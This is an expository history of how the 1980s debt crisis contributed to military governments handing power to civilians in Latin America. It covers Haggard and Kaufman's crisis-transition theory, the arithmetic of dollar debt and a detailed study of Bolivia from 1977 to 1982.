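# Economic crisis and the end of military rule in Latin America in the 1980s

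## The military governments and the debt crisis of 1982

Between 1982 and 1985 the armed forces of Bolivia, Argentina, Uruguay and Brazil handed government back to elected civilians. Soldiers had ruled all four countries for much of the 1970s, when foreign banks lent more to Latin America than ever before. All four then had recessions and trouble with their creditors before the officers left. It is not clear that the economic trouble caused the departures, because Chile had one of the deepest slumps in the region and General Augusto Pinochet governed there until 1990.

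The four governments took different forms. A junta, or committee of military commanders, ruled Argentina. Brazil's generals governed in turn for fixed terms, and Bolivia's mostly came to power by overthrowing one another.

| Country | Coup | Form of rule | Handover to civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | August 1971, with several more up to July 1980 | Successive strongmen, with brief civilian interludes | October 1982 |
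| Argentina | March 1976 | Junta of the three service commanders, which chose the president | December 1983 |
| Uruguay | June 1973 | Senior officers ruling collectively, behind civilian presidents until 1981 | March 1985 |
| Brazil | March–April 1964 | Five generals in turn as president | March 1985 |

Some chronologies, including the College of Wooster's, date the end of military rule in Uruguay to 1984, when the election was held, but the winner took office in March 1985.

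### The economic case for the coups

Officers presented themselves as the cure for disorder under civilian governments, including economic disorder. Argentina in 1975–76 is the clearest example. In *Democratic Breakdown in Argentina, 1976*, Mainwaring (2023) describes a government that had lost control of its budget, with a deficit of 17 percent of GDP in 1975. Annualized inflation reached around 3,500 percent in July of that year and 3,000 percent in the first quarter of 1976. Mainwaring calls this hyperinflation, but it fell short of the usual threshold of 50 percent a month. An annual rate of 3,500 percent is about 35 percent a month, which reduces the value of a wage by a quarter by the end of the month.

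Prices were only part of the problem. Left-wing guerrillas were carrying out bombings, kidnappings and assassinations, and so were right-wing death squads that the state had created and funded. Strikers and students were seizing factories and universities. Mainwaring gives more weight to the fear of revolution, the violence and the government's incompetence than to conflict over the distribution of income. By 1976, groups that had welcomed the return of democracy three years earlier were calling for a coup.

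Guillermo O'Donnell, an Argentine political scientist, offered a more ambitious economic explanation that was popular at the time. He argued that Latin American countries had industrialized first by making simple consumer goods for the home market. Once that market was full, growth stalled, and inflation, foreign debt and payments deficits followed. The next stage, making machinery and intermediate goods, required foreign capital. Governments tried to attract it by holding down wages, and they needed soldiers to do this against strong unions. In the late 1970s the SSRC, a US council that supports social research, backed a working group on this theory, and its members had doubts. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay were at quite different levels of industrialization when their coups came. In some of them, the ideological polarization before the coup did not seem to be a by-product of economics.

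The economy was one of several grounds for the coups, but it mattered more once the officers were in office. They had suppressed or tightly controlled elections, parties and unions, and on the whole they did not try to build mass movements of their own. The same SSRC account describes governments that settled for the apathetic acceptance of most of the population and left policy to technocrats. Rulers of this kind can justify their power by little except order and competence. Haggard and Kaufman (1989), in *The Politics of Stabilization and Structural Adjustment*, wrote that the crisis of the 1980s had "delegitimated military governance" in a number of Latin American countries, though they warned that the link between economic and political change is hard to establish precisely.

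### How the region came to owe $327 billion

External debt is what a country's government and firms owe to foreign lenders. Latin America's was mostly in US dollars. It grew from about $29 billion at the end of 1970 to $159 billion at the end of 1978 and $327 billion at the end of 1982, according to *The LDC Debt Crisis* (1997), a history by the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits.

The lending boom began after oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74. Oil-exporting countries put much of their new income into dollar deposits at international banks, which lent the money to oil-importing countries that suddenly needed more dollars to pay for oil. American banks also wanted new business because their best corporate customers had begun to borrow directly from investors. The US government approved of the lending, and William Seidman, an economic adviser to President Ford, later recalled that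 the administration had told the large banks it was "perhaps a patriotic duty".

For a while, the loans were cheap for the borrowers. Devlin and Ffrench-Davis (1995), in *The Great Latin America Debt Crisis*, put international inflation at 12 percent a year between 1973 and 1981, which left the real interest rate on bank loans close to zero and sometimes below it. Meanwhile, the region's exports were growing by about 8 percent a year in real terms. Under these conditions, a country can borrow heavily while its debts shrink relative to its income. Brazil invested much of the money, while in Argentina, Chile and Uruguay it financed a surge of imports.

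A typical loan came from a syndicate of banks and carried a floating interest rate, set one or two percentage points above LIBOR, the rate at which banks in London lent to one another. The rate was reset about every six months. The banks raised their own funds at LIBOR, so their margin was safe whatever happened to interest rates. Bértola and Ocampo (2012) point out in *Latin America's Debt Crisis and "Lost Decade"* that this arrangement moved the risk of a rise in rates from the lender to the borrower. Roughly two-thirds of the debt of developing countries carried floating rates.

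In late 1979 the US Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker, began to raise interest rates steeply to stop inflation at home. LIBOR averaged 15.8 percent over 1981 and 1982, according to the FDIC, and each extra percentage point added about $2 billion a year to developing countries' combined interest payments. High American rates also strengthened the dollar, which gained 11 percent against the strongest other currencies in 1981 and 17 percent through most of 1982, making dollar debts more expensive to repay in other currencies. Then the rich countries went into recession and the prices of minerals and farm goods fell, so Latin American exporters earned fewer dollars while debt payments were rising.

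Latin America's debt doubled between 1978 and 1982, and most new bank loans in those years went to pay interest on old loans or to keep up consumption. In Argentina, Mexico and Venezuela, savers who expected a devaluation moved almost $70 billion abroad between 1979 and 1982, equal to about two-thirds of the capital that came in.

Arthur Burns, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, warned in 1977 that banks might be lending more than was prudent. Few listened, and in 1981 officials of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency, still saw no cause for alarm. Bértola and Ocampo think the shocks were hard to foresee because international interest rates had never been so high for so long, and the last comparable fall in commodity prices was in the 1920s and 1930s. They seem right about the size of the shocks, but the loan contracts made it clear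 that borrowers would pay more if interest rates rose.

### August 1982 and the end of lending

On 12 August 1982 Mexico's finance minister, Jesús Silva Herzog, told the heads of the Federal Reserve, the US Treasury and the IMF that his country could not make the payment due four days later. Mexico owed $80 billion. Within 48 hours, as Haggard and Kaufman recount, the US government had put together a rescue that included a $1 billion advance payment for Mexican oil, and the Federal Reserve persuaded other central banks to join a bridging loan.

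The haste was due to the banks' exposure. At the end of 1982, the eight largest US international banks had on average lent developing countries more than twice their own capital and reserves. If the big debtors had stopped paying and the banks had recorded the losses honestly, several would have been insolvent.

Each bank now wanted to lend less, in Mexico and everywhere else, and this did more damage than the missed payments. In 1981 Latin America had run a current account deficit equal to 6 percent of its GDP, which means roughly that it spent that much more abroad than it earned there and covered the gap with foreign capital. When banks stopped lending, the gap had to close, and interest still fell due. As Devlin and Ffrench-Davis describe it, countries that had been spending more than they produced now had to spend less than they produced and send the difference to their creditors. A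 country can do this slowly by exporting more, but to do it within a year it has to cut imports, and factories that cannot import parts lay off workers.

By October 1983, 27 countries, 16 of them in Latin America, had rescheduled their bank debts or were negotiating to do so, each on its own. According to Sims and Romero in *Latin American Debt Crisis of the 1980s*, the banks usually postponed repayment, and the IMF and other official lenders supplied enough money to cover the interest. In return, the debtor promised to close its budget deficit and reform its economy. Governments often found it easier to freeze wages, dismiss state employees and cut spending on health, education and public works than to end subsidies to state companies. Unemployment rose and incomes fell. Ocampo (2014) calculates in *The Latin American Debt Crisis in Historical Perspective* that the region's GDP per head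 fell from 112 to 98 percent of the world average over the "lost decade".

Creditors did not accept the need for outright debt relief until 1989, under a plan named after US treasury secretary Nicholas Brady. By then, none of the four military governments was still in power. Bolivia's military had given up power in October 1982, only two months after Mexico's announcement, so the general halt in lending can hardly explain its exit by itself.

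### What happens when the dollars run out

A balance-of-payments crisis is a shortage of foreign currency that forces a country to devalue, cut imports or stop paying its debts. The loss of foreign loans can cause one directly. A government can also cause one by fixing its exchange rate while running a budget deficit, as several governments in the region did.

To fix the price of the dollar, a central bank has to sell dollars at that price to anyone who asks. In *A Framework for Studying the Monetary and Fiscal History of Latin America*, Kehoe, Nicolini and Sargent describe what happens when lenders will not finance the deficit and the central bank creates money to cover it. People end up with more pesos than they want and exchange the excess for dollars, so the central bank's reserves fall. Meanwhile, prices stay stable because the fixed rate keeps imports cheap, which can make it look as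 if the government has brought inflation under control.

Suppose a central bank has $3 billion in reserves and loses $1 billion a year defending a fixed exchange rate. The rate will not last three years. Anyone still holding pesos when the reserves run out will take the loss from the devaluation, so everyone wants to change their money before everyone else does. At some point savers see that the reserves could not survive a run, and they start one. The bank loses in days reserves that might have lasted another year or more. It then has to let the currency fall, import prices jump, and the inflation that the fixed rate had held back arrives.

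Printing money also causes inflation without any exchange-rate promise. A government's accounts have to balance in the following sense:

*primary deficit + interest = new borrowing + newly created money*

The primary balance is revenue minus non-interest spending, and a primary deficit is a negative primary balance. A government can run a deficit for years while creating little money, as long as lenders will finance it. Once they refuse, it has to raise taxes, cut spending, default on the interest or create money.

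Suppose the public holds money worth a tenth of a year's output and the government prints enough to cover a deficit of 5 percent of output. At the initial prices, it must increase the money stock by half in a year. Output has not grown by half, so people with extra money bid up prices. They also learn to hold less cash as it loses value. If their holdings shrink to a twentieth of output, the government must double the money stock to cover the same deficit. A deficit that would be unremarkable in a country with good credit can therefore lead to extreme inflation in one that cannot borrow. In their country studies, Kehoe and colleagues find that, as expected, governments that defaulted and kept running deficits got inflation. However, they take the deficits as given and acknowledge that their framework cannot explain the recessions.

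### The arithmetic of a dollar debt

Devaluation was supposed to help a country export its way out of trouble. It also made the debt larger. Economists measure the burden of debt against GDP, and when the debt is in dollars and the country earns pesos, the ratio follows this rule, a simplified form of the budget accounting in Kehoe and colleagues:

*next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + real interest) × (1 + real depreciation) ÷ (1 + growth) − primary balance*

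Real interest is the interest rate on the dollar debt, adjusted for US inflation. Real depreciation is the rise in the price of the dollar beyond the difference between domestic and US inflation. The primary balance is measured as a share of GDP. The rule assumes that all the debt is in dollars and that the government does not print money to finance itself or take on others' debts.

Take a country that owes 40 percent of GDP. It pays 6 percent real interest, which is about the peak that Bértola and Ocampo estimate for the region in 1981–82. Its currency depreciates by 50 percent in real terms, its economy shrinks by 3 percent and its primary budget is in balance. Then:

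*40 × 1.06 × 1.50 ÷ 0.97 = 65.6*

The ratio has risen from 40 to about 66 percent in one year, although the government borrowed only to pay the interest. Without the depreciation, it would have reached 43.7 percent, and the government could have held it at 40 with a primary surplus of 3.7 percent of GDP, which is painful but feasible. With the depreciation, the required surplus is nearly 26 percent, which no finance minister can deliver.

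Esquivel, Kehoe and Nicolini find in *Lessons from the Monetary and Fiscal History of Latin America* that Mexico's foreign debt rose by 17.2 percentage points of GDP in 1982, 11.1 of them because of real depreciation. Argentina's debt rose from 15 to 68 percent of GDP between 1980 and 1983, mostly for the same reason. To raise its debt that much by overspending, Argentina would have had to run primary deficits of more than 17 percent of GDP for three years in a row.

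Official budgets also left out large obligations, so a government that looked solvent in its published accounts could prove insolvent a few months later. Mexico's primary deficit in 1982 was 3.4 percent of GDP, but Esquivel and colleagues find another 13.6 percent in obligations that the budget did not show, including the cost of taking over failed banks. Firms and banks had also borrowed in dollars, and when the peso fell and they could not repay, the state covered much of the debt.

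Scholars have long disagreed about who was to blame for the crisis. Esquivel and colleagues argue that governments that would not match spending to revenue were the main cause of the region's instability. Bértola and Ocampo emphasize the cycle of foreign lending and the interest-rate shock, and note that the crisis struck tightly regulated Brazil as well as the more liberalized economies to its south. The two views overlap, since Esquivel and colleagues accept that US policy triggered the debt crisis and made it worse. They also accept that a country can have a crisis without a large budget deficit, as Chile did in 1982, when most of the borrowing had been private. The foreign shocks largely explain why so many countries fell into crisis at once, but they explain much less about why some fared so much worse than others. That had more to do with how much each country had borrowed, in which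 currency, and what its government had promised about the exchange rate.

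## Haggard and Kaufman on why economic crisis ends authoritarian rule

A military government that runs out of dollars can ration imports, stop paying foreign banks, print money and stay in office. The best-known explanation of why so many left anyway comes from Haggard and Kaufman, political scientists at the University of California, San Diego, and Rutgers University. In *The political economy of democratic transitions* (1995), they compared twelve countries in Latin America and Asia. They returned to the subject in an article of the same title for *Transitions to Democracy* (1997), a special issue of the journal *Comparative Politics*.

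Haggard and Kaufman argue that economic crisis makes unelected rulers more likely to leave government, whether they negotiate their exit or their opponents force them out. They also argue that rulers who leave during a crisis get worse terms than those who leave in good times. These claims are in some tension, because officers who expect bad terms have a reason to stay.

### Twelve countries

A crisis transition is a change to elected government during severe economic trouble. Haggard and Kaufman's examples are Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Peru, Uruguay and the Philippines. They class Chile, South Korea, Thailand and Turkey as non-crisis transitions because the economy was doing well when the change came. They discuss Mexico and Taiwan in a separate chapter because each was governed by a dominant party that was still in office when the book came out.

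Some governments survived a crisis and left power later, so the survivors do not form a separate group. The book covers both outcomes in a single chapter, "Surviving Crises, Withdrawing in Good Times". Chile's military government did both, outlasting the slump of 1982 and leaving in 1990, after growth had returned. Brazil is the most debatable member of the crisis group, because its generals began a gradual opening in 1974, long before the debt crisis, and output was growing again by the time they left.

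Twelve cases can show how a crisis led to an exit, but not how often crises do so. Most of Latin America was in economic trouble in the early 1980s, so almost any government that fell there would have fallen in hard times, whatever the reason. Comparing these governments with those that survived a crisis therefore matters more than counting crisis transitions. There was little dispute about the general link between bad economies and the fall of dictatorships. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, counted it among the few reasonably well-established findings in a field where scholars had challenged almost everything else.

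### From lost income to a divided army

A dictator needs a ruling coalition of officers, officials, firms and other groups whose support keeps him in power. Although they cannot vote him out, they can judge him by what they receive. He can give them more without taking it from anyone else when the economy is growing, but in a crisis he has to choose whom to disappoint. In the conference paper *Regime Change in Authoritarian States*, Tyler describes this as a loss of credibility, since leaders who can no longer deliver goods and services cannot make believable promises to their allies or to the public.

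The political effect of a crisis depends on who is disappointed and what they can do about it. According to Wikisum's *Haggard and Kaufman*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, the fate of a regime in crisis depended on private business, middle-class and popular organizations, and the military and political leaders who controlled the means of repression. The notes' host does not vouch for their accuracy.

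Business owners had often welcomed the coups, which protected them from strikes and expropriation. By the early 1980s the generals had crushed the guerrillas and the unions, so owners needed this protection less. Meanwhile the crisis had ended cheap credit and cheap imports, and governments were making abrupt decisions about exchange rates and debts that could bankrupt a firm. Owners who had no say in these decisions had some reason to prefer a government they could lobby in public. Losing their support hurts a regime more than the anger of people it never relied on, because owners can also stop investing and move their money abroad. Capital flight alone is poor evidence of a political break, though, since even owners who support the generals will buy dollars if they expect a devaluation.

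Falling wages and lost jobs bring out unions, students and professional associations as well. Protest makes it harder to stay in power and lets scattered opponents see how many others agree with them. It is unclear whether protest started the transitions or followed them. Geddes reports that most observers of Latin America thought popular mobilization came late, when democratization was already under way and protest had become less dangerous. Protest may have pushed the officers further and faster than they intended, but in most countries it did not start the process. If this is right, some of the protest resulted from the officers' retreat.

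In almost every case, according to Wikisum, the proximate cause of the rulers' exit was a split within the military and political elite, and Haggard and Kaufman asked how the economy helped to produce it. A crisis gives officers more to disagree about. They may disagree over policy, such as whether to devalue the currency or cut the military budget, and over whether governing is still worth the damage it does to the armed forces. Officers who ran secret prisons also fear a civilian government more than those who spent the same years commanding garrisons do.

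Officers who give up power can also return to the armed forces, whereas a ruling party has no comparable institution to fall back on. Menegazzo (2024), in the student thesis *Journeys to Democratization*, summarizes the argument of the political scientists Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan that officers see the armed forces as a permanent part of the state, with interests that outlast any government, so they may hand the government to civilians in order to repair the institution. Geddes likewise finds that military rule tends to break down from within, whereas factions in a single-party regime have stronger reasons to stick together. She argues that regimes built around one man are also fairly resistant to internal splits, unless economic conditions become so calamitous that the leader can no longer pay for loyalty.

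Another possible explanation for Chile is that Pinochet's government survived because of how he had organized it, and that economic management made little difference. He held far more personal power than the Argentine or Uruguayan commanders.

### Why divided militaries managed worse

Haggard and Kaufman also thought that divided military governments were less competent at managing crises. Stabilizing an economy imposes losses at once and brings benefits later, if at all, so a finance minister needs protection from the people who are losing. In a united government, the minister can refuse the navy's request for ships, but a divided government grants it because the navy's support may decide who becomes the next president.

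Division harms the economy even before anyone changes policy, because savers can see it. Suppose a minister promises to hold the exchange rate for a year, but savers think there is an even chance that a rival faction will replace him with someone who raises the price of the dollar by 40 percent. They then expect the dollar to gain 20 percent on average. Banks must pay about 20 percentage points more on peso deposits than on dollar deposits to keep savers in pesos. Firms have to borrow at these rates, and many fail. If banks do not pay the extra interest, savers move into dollars and the central bank loses its reserves. If everyone expected the minister to stay, keeping the same promise would do much less damage.

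So a crisis can divide the officers, and their division can then deepen the crisis. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Officers quarrel over promotions and the succession, and the services compete with one another, even when the economy is booming. Such conflicts could cause both bad economic policy and the military's eventual exit from power, making the crisis look like a cause of the exit when it wasn't. The order of events helps to separate these possibilities. If the officers were already divided before the downturn, the crisis explains less of the exit.

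### Why middle-income countries

According to Wikisum, Haggard and Kaufman expected crisis to have its strongest effect in middle-income countries, because rulers of poorer countries face less organized societies. Falling incomes lead to political pressure more easily where there are business associations, large unions and universities. Scattered farmers can lose just as much but have no way to act together.

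The expectation also fits the S-shaped curve Geddes draws to relate development to democracy. Very poor countries are almost all authoritarian and rich ones almost all democratic, while middle-income countries have about an even chance of being democratic. A recession or an unlucky decision can make a difference there that it could not make in very poor or rich countries.

Africa is awkward for this argument. It is listed in the same Wikisum notes, alongside Latin America, as a region where crisis hastened the collapse of authoritarian governments, and most African countries were poor. Geddes cites a study of 42 of them by Michael Bratton and Nicolas van de Walle, who found that transitions tended to come from below, with rulers resisting for as long as they could. Poverty may affect how a crisis brings down a government more than how likely it is to do so. Bolivia was by far the poorest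 country in this history, so the effect should be weakest there, although its unions were unusually strong for a country at its income level.

Why rulers leave is also a separate question from why democracy follows. Geddes counted 85 authoritarian regimes that had ended since 1974. Thirty had given way to democracies that survived, and 34 to new authoritarian regimes. The Great Depression of the 1930s had helped bring dictators to power in Latin America, and *Crisis and Democracy in Latin America* (1991), an article in *World Politics*, treats the spread of democracy during the debt crisis as a paradox.

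Part of the answer is probably that a depression discredits whoever is in office. In 1930 Argentina and Brazil had civilian presidents, so soldiers could present themselves as the alternative, but in 1982 the soldiers were in office. That would explain why the change in the 1980s was toward civilian rule, but it has little to do with middle incomes or splits among officers.

### What departing rulers can secure

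Terms of exit are what departing rulers secure for themselves, such as amnesty, reserved powers, or control over the timetable and electoral rules. Haggard and Kaufman found that these rulers had much more control over the negotiations where they had managed the economy well.

Each side's bargaining power depends on what it loses by waiting. Rulers in a growing economy can prolong talks. They may have a candidate who could win an election, and their business allies still worry about what an elected government would do. The opposition may accept a constitution it dislikes because the alternative is more years of dictatorship. In a crisis, rulers lose supporters every month they wait, so the opposition can hold out for better terms. As Geddes reports the argument, rulers who leave in a crisis find it harder to get agreement on institutions that would keep later politics and policy moderate.

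She calls the general point about bargaining power "highly plausible if not earthshaking", but it becomes contentious when scholars apply it to particular countries. Felipe Agüero, a political scientist who made a similar argument, counted the Chilean and Brazilian militaries among those that had governed effectively and could therefore protect themselves. Haggard and Kaufman agreed with him about bargaining power but disagreed about which regimes had been strong. Brazil is presumably the main difference, since they class its exit as a crisis transition. The argument can become circular, because if a historian calls a regime strong for getting good terms, those terms cannot then be evidence that strength matters.

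Linz and Stepan explain the terms on which militaries leave power without giving the economy a central place. In Menegazzo's summary, a military keeps more of its privileges when the coalition pushing it out is weak. If a small clique has ruled without consulting the other officers, the rest of the army is more willing to see the clique put on trial. Argentina complicates the comparison because its officers left power after losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, and that defeat would have weakened their bargaining position even in an economic boom.

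Scholars also disagree about how long such terms matter. Geddes suspected that what departing rulers win may matter only briefly. *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2017) argues instead that outgoing regimes often write constitutions that shield their elites from the law and give them an unfair advantage after democratization. Haggard and Kaufman could be right about the terms at the moment of exit under either view.

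### The alternative: bargaining between elites

Their main rivals explained transitions mainly by leaders' choices. Guillermo O'Donnell had explained the coups economically, but in 1986 he and Philippe Schmitter argued that every transition begins, directly or indirectly, with important divisions inside the regime. Hardliners want to keep power by force, while softliners think the regime needs some form of consent and are willing to talk to opposition moderates. The result depends on how well each side judges the other, and partly on luck. Haggard and Kaufman (2016) later wrote in *Democratization During the Third Wave* that this early work largely treated transitions as open or tacit negotiations over the rulers' exit, ending in a founding election.

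Adam Przeworski modeled the choices as a game. Reformers in the government relax controls a little, hoping to draw some opponents into a broader dictatorship. If people use their new freedom to organize independently, the reformers must either join a crackdown or go on to free elections. Their choice depends on whether they think a crackdown would work.

A simplified version shows where the economy comes in. Suppose officers value power after a successful crackdown at 10, a failed crackdown at −20, and a negotiated exit with an amnesty at 0. If *p* is the chance of success, they will crack down when:

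*10p − 20(1 − p) > 0*

Fighting is worth the risk only when *p*, the chance of success, is above two-thirds. Suppose a crisis empties the treasury, so that power is worth only 4. The chance of success must then be above five-sixths. Officers who put it at three in four would fight before the crisis but negotiate during it, as Haggard and Kaufman's main claim implies.

But the crisis is also supposed to worsen the terms on which the officers leave. If the opposition now refuses an amnesty, leaving might be worth −5 instead of 0. The officers then crack down whenever *p* is above five-eighths, so those who put it at three in four will fight after all. For a crisis to bring about exit on bad terms, it must make repression less likely to work as well as make power less valuable. A split in the military makes repression less likely to work because a commander who doubts his colleagues cannot count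 on their troops. If the chance of success falls to one half, the officers leave even without an amnesty. A military that stays united through the same crisis may hold on more stubbornly than before, because it has more to lose by leaving.

The two approaches are therefore compatible in principle. Bargaining accounts describe how leaders choose among their options, and Haggard and Kaufman ask what made some options so much worse in 1982 than in 1978. Both expect the rulers to split just before they leave power, so evidence of a split does not favor either approach. The approaches differ over what caused the split. If the cause was personal rivalry or a misjudged reform, and the economy was only background, O'Donnell and Schmitter have the better explanation. By 2016 Haggard and Kaufman thought that the search for a single theory of democratization was probably misguided, and they recommended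 looking for combinations of causes and for different routes to the same result.

### What the cases should show

Readers can test each step of the argument against the country histories. The most important evidence is the dates of events for the steps leading to the military's exit, and the agreements for the terms of that exit.

| Claim | Evidence in its favor | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
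| Crisis costs rulers their business support | Business groups that backed the regime turn on it after the economy worsens | They stay loyal, or broke away while the economy was growing |
| Protest adds to the pressure to leave | Strikes and demonstrations grow before officers commit themselves to leaving | They grow only after officers have set a timetable |
| Crisis divides the officers, and the split brings about exit | Quarrels over policy or over staying in office sharpen after the downturn | The split is older or has another cause, or a united command decides to leave |
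| Divided militaries manage crises worse | Ministers and programs change with the balance between factions | A united command facing similar shocks does just as badly |
| The effect is strongest in middle-income countries | The economy matters less to the exit in Bolivia than in its richer neighbors | It matters as much in Bolivia, or more |
| Exit during a crisis brings weaker terms | Officers who leave in a crisis fail to secure amnesties, reserved powers or favorable rules | They secure about as much as Chile's officers did in 1990 |

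## Bolivia, 1977–1982

Bolivia was the poorest of the four countries, so Haggard and Kaufman's account should fit it least well. It is also a complicated test because the military withdrew from power twice. The first withdrawal began in late 1977, before the economy was in obvious trouble, and a coup ended it in July 1980. The second came during a slump and put an elected president in office in October 1982.

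Dunkerley, in *Bolivia 1980-1981*, a working paper he wrote in May 1982, counted ten presidents and eight successful or failed coups in the previous four years. These were the main changes of government:

| President | Took office | How |
|---|---|---|
| General Hugo Banzer | August 1971 | Coup |
| General Juan Pereda | July 1978 | Coup, after a fraudulent election |
| General David Padilla | November 1978 | Coup by officers who wanted an honest election |
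| Walter Guevara | Mid-1979 | Civilian, chosen by Congress after an inconclusive election |
| Colonel Alberto Natusch | November 1979 | Coup; he lasted about two weeks |
| Lidia Gueiler | November 1979 | Civilian, interim president under a compromise with the army |
| General Luis García Meza | July 1980 | Coup, after Hernán Siles Zuazo won an election |
| General Celso Torrelio | September 1981 | Chosen by the armed forces, after a brief junta |
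| General Guido Vildoso | July 1982 | Named by the high command |
| Hernán Siles Zuazo | October 1982 | Civilian, elected by the Congress of 1980 |

### Borrowing in the good years

Banzer governed for seven years, helped by high oil prices and a farming boom around Santa Cruz, the eastern city that was his political base. He also held down wages. In *La experiencia populista de los años ochenta*, the Bolivian economist Morales calculates that the average real wage fell 17.2 percent between 1971 and 1981, although the economy grew for most of that time.

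In 1974 Bolivia had a trade surplus of 8.5 percent of GDP, but Banzer's government began to run primary deficits rather than pay off debt. In *The History of Bolivia*, Kehoe, Machicado and Peres-Cajías find that governments ran these deficits from 1974 to 1985 even as export prices improved relative to import prices. Most of the money funded a boom in public investment.

State enterprises did much of the borrowing. Their debt rose from 8.4 percent of GDP in 1969 to 24.7 percent in 1973, then settled at around 19 percent. Between 1971 and 1977 the general government's primary deficit averaged 3.1 percent of GDP a year, and Kehoe and colleagues find a further 4.4 percent a year that the official budget does not explain. They attribute most of it to state enterprises, though they admit this is partly a guess. The enterprises often left investment out of their accounts, and three state banks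 made loans to well-connected borrowers who never repaid them.

The debt did not look dangerous at the time. It fell from 60.3 percent of GDP in 1972 to 46.7 percent in 1977 because US inflation and Bolivian growth together exceeded the interest rate. This reduced the burden by an average of 3.8 percent of GDP a year between 1971 and 1977. Over the next nine years, interest rates rose, the economy shrank, and servicing the debt added 1.6 percent of GDP a year to the government's obligations. The budget had depended on the earlier conditions and was now short by more than 5 percent of GDP a year.

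A common explanation for such borrowing, which Amador notes in *Discussion of the History of Bolivia*, is that politicians who expect to lose office soon spend now and leave the debt to their successors. This explanation fits Bolivia's history in general better than it fits Banzer, whose government Dunkerley considers the most secure the country had had in modern times. Perhaps no Bolivian president felt secure enough to plan for repayment.

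Banzer's government had also fixed the exchange rate in 1973. The central bank's net reserves began to fall in 1978 and were negative by 1979, meaning the bank owed more foreign currency than it held. Export prices were still improving, but the state enterprises that produced most exports were selling less abroad. Bolivia thus had a balance-of-payments crisis, with largely domestic causes, about three years before Mexico's default.

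### Three elections and four coups

In 1977 Banzer announced a political opening that he expected to control. In December the wives of four jailed miners went on hunger strike for their husbands' release and a general amnesty. The strike spread so quickly that Banzer gave in to most of their demands in January 1978, and workers across the country began to form unions again. Dunkerley traces his retreat to corruption, pressure from the Carter administration, worsening terms on foreign loans and resentment among officers outside his circle. Economic crisis explains little of this first withdrawal, since the loans are the only economic cause Dunkerley lists and reserves had not yet begun to fall.

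The economic crisis explains more of what happened to the civilian governments. The IMF wanted a devaluation and spending cuts, which Padilla's short military government avoided. Guevara, the interim president who followed, favored austerity but had no majority. He proposed postponing the next election and forming a coalition that could carry out the austerity measures, but the main parties refused. Natusch seized power on 1 November 1979. Miners went on strike, peasants blocked the roads and the United States cut off aid, and Natusch lost power within about two weeks.

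Economic trouble weakened Bolivia's elected politicians, as it later weakened the generals. Gueiler devalued the peso by 25 percent within two weeks of taking office. Peasants blocked the roads again, but union leaders held back because they feared a larger protest would bring down the government and let the army return.

On 29 June 1980 Siles Zuazo's left-of-center alliance, the UDP, won 507,173 votes, nearly twice as many as its closest rival. In talks with the military he refused to guarantee that the top commanders would keep their jobs. García Meza, the army commander, took power on 17 July, before the new government could take office, even though this meant taking over an economy short of dollars.

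### Who abandoned García Meza

García Meza hoped to copy the long dictatorships of Chile and Argentina. He banned parties and independent unions, and his interior minister, Colonel Luis Arce Gómez, ran a paramilitary force of 7,000 men by the end of 1980. García Meza said his government might last "five, ten or twenty years", but he lost the presidency after a little over a year.

García Meza's government had very little money. The United States refused to deal with him, first because he had overthrown an elected government and then, under Reagan, because of his associates' part in the cocaine trade. The IMF withheld loans for 15 months. *De Bolivia a Argentina* (Rossi 2022) describes how Argentina's military government offered credit and favorable prices for Bolivian gas, but Dunkerley thought the aid very modest.

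By January 1981 the state was three months behind in paying its employees. The government froze wages, removed subsidies on fuel and food, and made employers and workers pay more of the cost of social security. The measures saved about $200 million and, by one estimate, raised prices by more than 35 percent. They also hurt groups that might have supported a right-wing dictatorship. Private mine owners said their costs would rise by $35 million when the industry was already losing $39 million a year. In April mine owners allied with Banzer won control of the national business confederation, the CEPB, and used it to press the government.

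Santa Cruz broke with García Meza even sooner. He had cut its share of oil royalties and backed a state sugar project that would compete with local growers. On 10 February the city held a one-day general strike, and the local garrison did not act against it. Two weeks later García Meza dismissed Arce to try to satisfy Banzer, Washington and his other critics on the right.

Peasants had been important allies of earlier military presidents, but the subsidy cuts hurt them badly. García Meza could not afford to win back their support with better prices or other favors, and few came to his defense.

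By August 1981 the government was close to bankruptcy. In the first half of the year exports were 19 percent lower than a year earlier, and the mines were working at less than half capacity. Savers were sending about $3.5 million abroad every day. About five weeks of that outflow would equal all the fixed-term deposits in Bolivian banks.

Meanwhile, officers repeatedly tried to remove García Meza. The most serious attempt began in Santa Cruz on 3 August and won over most garrisons in the south, east and north. García Meza resigned within a day, but a junta loyal to him held on in La Paz and persuaded one rebel leader to abandon the revolt. The IMF then made it known that it would not lend until the political situation was settled. People in La Paz understood this to mean a single president with the backing of most of the military who was willing to devalue. The armed forces chose Torrelio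 as president in September.

### From Torrelio to Siles Zuazo

Torrelio did not plan to leave office quickly. Miners at Huanuni, one of the largest camps, struck in November and December 1981 and again in February 1982, and miners elsewhere joined them. He conceded an independent union and higher wages at Huanuni, and later promised elections for 1983. Tin made up at least half of Bolivia's exports, so a few thousand miners could put unusual pressure on a government that needed dollars. This may be why economic discontent was so effective in a country with few other large industries.

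In February 1982 Torrelio devalued the currency by 76 percent, a step García Meza had avoided. On Morales' figures, real wages at the end of the year were 39.7 percent below their 1971 level, which implies a fall of about 27 percent in 1982 alone. Morales thinks the resulting labor unrest helped bring down the last military government.

Bolivia's external debt rose from 45.1 to 100.4 percent of GDP between 1981 and 1982. A fall in the currency can raise the ratio this much with little new borrowing, and Kehoe and colleagues attribute 51.4 of the 55.3 percentage points to real depreciation. They calculate that depreciation since 1980 accounted for 64 percent of the 1983 ratio and accumulated deficits for the other 36 percent. In their budget accounts they value the dollar at its black-market price, well above the official rate, so the size of the jump partly reflects that choice. The rise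 is poor evidence of a spending spree in the regime's last year, because Bolivia had borrowed most of the money earlier.

In mid-July 1982 the high command set elections for 24 April 1983 and a handover for that August, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bolivian military promises 1983 election, democracy* (1982). Within days, after García Meza's allies tried again to regain power, the high command replaced Torrelio with Vildoso, who had orders to return the country to democracy, as the Library of Congress' *Transition to Democracy* recounts. So the commanders had decided to leave before Mexico's default in August 1982. Bolivia had already lost most of its foreign credit in 1981, so the regional halt in lending added little.

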